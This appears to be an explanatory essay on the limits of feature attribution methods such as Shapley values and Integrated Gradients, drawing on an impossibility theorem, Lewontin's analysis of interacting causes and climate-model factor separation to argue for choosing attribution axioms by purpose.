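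The OR network shows how an irrelevant input can get a nonzero score. When a is 1 and b is 0, the value of a guarantees the output, so b is irrelevant. If absent inputs are averaged over, with 0 and 1 equally likely, the Shapley value gives 3/8 to a and −1/8 to b. The score for b is negative because learning only that b is 0 lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2. The score measures a change in expectation, not whether the value of b helps to guarantee the output.

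Cost sharing avoids much of this trouble because its baseline is that the customers order nothing, which can really happen. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that a network may have no input that represents absence, and that these methods may then be unsuitable. Circuit researchers can take baseline values from a real prompt, but a run that mixes activations from two prompts may still be unlike any run on real text.

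### What the scores can't predict

Increasing an input that has a positive score can lower the output, although people often expect it to raise the output further. Kumar and colleagues give an example with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so x receives a score of 2 there. But 2 is the highest possible output, so any change in x lowers it.

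*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this problem. A user wants to know how the output responds when one input moves within a fixed distance of its actual value, and must choose between two possible responses, such as rising and falling, from the scores alone. The theorem covers every method that satisfies efficiency and a weak form of additivity, under which an input's score in a sum of one-input functions depends only on that input's function. These methods include IG and the Shapley value.

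The theorem makes two assumptions. At least part of the baseline must lie outside the range that the user asks about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to follow either response inside the range and a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks with ReLU easily meet the second condition. Under these assumptions, any way of reading the scores satisfies

(worst-case chance of being right if the first response is true) + (worst-case chance if the second is true) ≤ 1

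A coin toss gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the scores offer no guaranteed advantage over guessing.

Two networks, each with one input, are enough to show why. The baseline is 0, the actual input is 1, and each network's output follows a straight line between the points in the table.

| Input | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the rising network | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Output of the falling network | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

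Efficiency gives the input a score of 1 in both networks, although increasing the input raises one output and lowers the other. If we change the first network's output at 0 to −5, the score becomes 6, while the network's behaviour near 1 stays the same. The problem arises because efficiency makes the score depend on the output at a distant baseline. A better rule for dividing interactions wouldn't solve it, since a network with only one input has no interaction term.

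The guarantee is a worst case, so the scores could still be useful for the networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They measured how well each method predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input. SHAP, a popular Shapley method, and IG did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

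The theorem still allows several uses. For a linear model, any method it covers correctly describes how the output responds to each input. The gradient correctly describes the response to a sufficiently small change. A user can also run the model repeatedly with different input values. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and we want to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in one input can move the output by 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives a 92% chance of detecting this with five random trials. For ten inputs together, they estimate that a chance above 90% requires about 20,000 trials.

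Activation patching also measures something different, because it moves a component all the way to its baseline. The theorem doesn't apply if the range includes the whole baseline. Even so, the Shapley value doesn't measure the effect of patching, as the AND and OR networks showed.

### Bricks and mortar

Biologists argued about dividing joint effects long before anyone applied Shapley values to neural networks. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, he says it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, we can't divide a single result among them, for example by saying how many inches of a man's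 height are due to his genes. In the running example, 2a + 3b is like the job where both men lay bricks, and 4ab is like the one where they divide the tasks. The philosopher Elliott Sober took up the same problem in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988).

Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by asking instead how much of the variation in a population came from differences in genes and how much from differences in environment. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on the population. Suppose one genotype grows taller than another in the cold and shorter in the heat. Genes appear important in a population that lives mostly in the cold, but may show no average effect in one spread evenly over all temperatures. Attribution has a similar limitation, because the size of a joint term depends on the baseline.

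Lewontin also warns against using such numbers to choose an intervention. Even if genes account for all the variation in a trait in one population, a simple change in environment could alter the trait completely. He recommends studying the norm of reaction, a table of the trait that results from each combination of genotype and environment. For a small network, the table of coalition worths provides the same kind of information.

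*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) reports wide agreement that in a single case neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit. This doesn't imply that each deserves half, because Lewontin's argument rules out an equal division of a joint effect as much as any other.

### Climate scientists divide interactions anyway

Climate scientists routinely divide joint effects. They run a model with some conditions changed and others not, and ask how much of the difference in temperature came from each factor, such as carbon dioxide, ice sheets or vegetation. One method averages each factor's effect over all the orders in which the changes could happen, and another splits every interaction term equally among its factors. In 2021 Daniel Lunt and colleagues showed that the two methods agree for up to four factors, and conjectured that they always agree. *Climate-model factor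 separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) proves the conjecture by showing that both methods compute the Shapley value, the first through its averaging formula and the second through its dividend formula.

Lunt and colleagues wanted a division to have four properties. The contributions should add up to the total and leave no separate residual. They should not depend on an arbitrary order, and they should change sign if we swap the start and end states. Jansma points out that the Shapley value isn't the only division with these properties. An equal split of the total among all factors also has all four, even if some factors have no effect. To exclude the equal split, we need another condition, such as the dummy axiom.

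Jansma's example uses a simplified climate model with 14 factors and a high-emissions scenario. The output is the number of degrees by which warming exceeds 2°C, summed over each year until 2100. The total is 141.3 degree-years, but the factors acting alone produce only 108.9, so 23% of the total comes from interactions. The threshold helps create these interactions, because a small amount of warming counts only if other factors have already pushed the temperature past 2°C. The Shapley value gives 126.8 degree-years to carbon dioxide and 17.5 to methane. These two scores sum to more than the total because some other factors have negative scores.

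The axioms suit this question better than they suit many questions about networks, because the baseline holds concentrations at their actual 1750 values and the purpose is to divide a total among named factors. The result shows that two conventions for dividing interactions are the same. It doesn't refute Lewontin, because it doesn't show that carbon dioxide's share is physically fixed at 126.8 degree-years. That score also need not equal the amount by which the total would fall if carbon dioxide had stayed at its 1750 level.

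### Measuring strength without describing the mechanism

Apollo Research offers a modest defence of its scores. Its researchers wanted to find groups of closely connected features, not to describe what each interaction computes. For this purpose it may not matter that a score can't distinguish AND from OR, since both inputs affect the output in both networks.

A score from a single input can still miss a strong interaction. For example, in the network that responds when exactly one input is on, IG gave both inputs 0 when both were on. Combining scores over many inputs helps. Suppose all four combinations of a and b are equally common, the baseline is zero, and we take the root mean square of a's scores.

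| Network | Score of a when both inputs are 1 | Root mean square over all four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 0.5 |

The connection that was invisible for one input is now clear, and the AND and OR networks have different scores. But we can't infer the mechanism from the score, because a network that computes about 0.35a and ignores b also gives a root mean square of 0.25 for a.

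One commenter worried that combining data loses the details of particular cases, which may help find errors and exceptions. The authors replied that it loses information about what an interaction does, but not necessarily about how strong it is. They suggested setting the threshold for a connection low enough to keep connections that matter on only a few examples.

### Choosing axioms for a purpose

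Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that researchers should choose a method by its purpose, including for group scores. Someone looking for strong interactions among exactly three inputs may prefer a method that assigns all larger terms to groups of three. Someone interested in every group of up to three may prefer one that spreads those terms over smaller groups too. Kumar and colleagues also recommend methods designed for particular uses, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task before looking for a method that solves it directly.

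The same approach works for single scores. To find out what happens when one component fails, a researcher should remove it and accept that the effects of removing each component won't sum to the total. To find out whether a component is sufficient, the researcher should add it alone to the baseline. Efficiency is appropriate for dividing a total, and symmetry is appropriate when the components don't differ in any way relevant to the question.

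A project can have several of these purposes. Someone building a circuit may want efficient scores to compare components from different layers without double counting, and may also want to find components that can replace each other. One list of scores probably won't serve both purposes, but the researcher can use efficient scores to choose candidates and then remove them one at a time and in groups.
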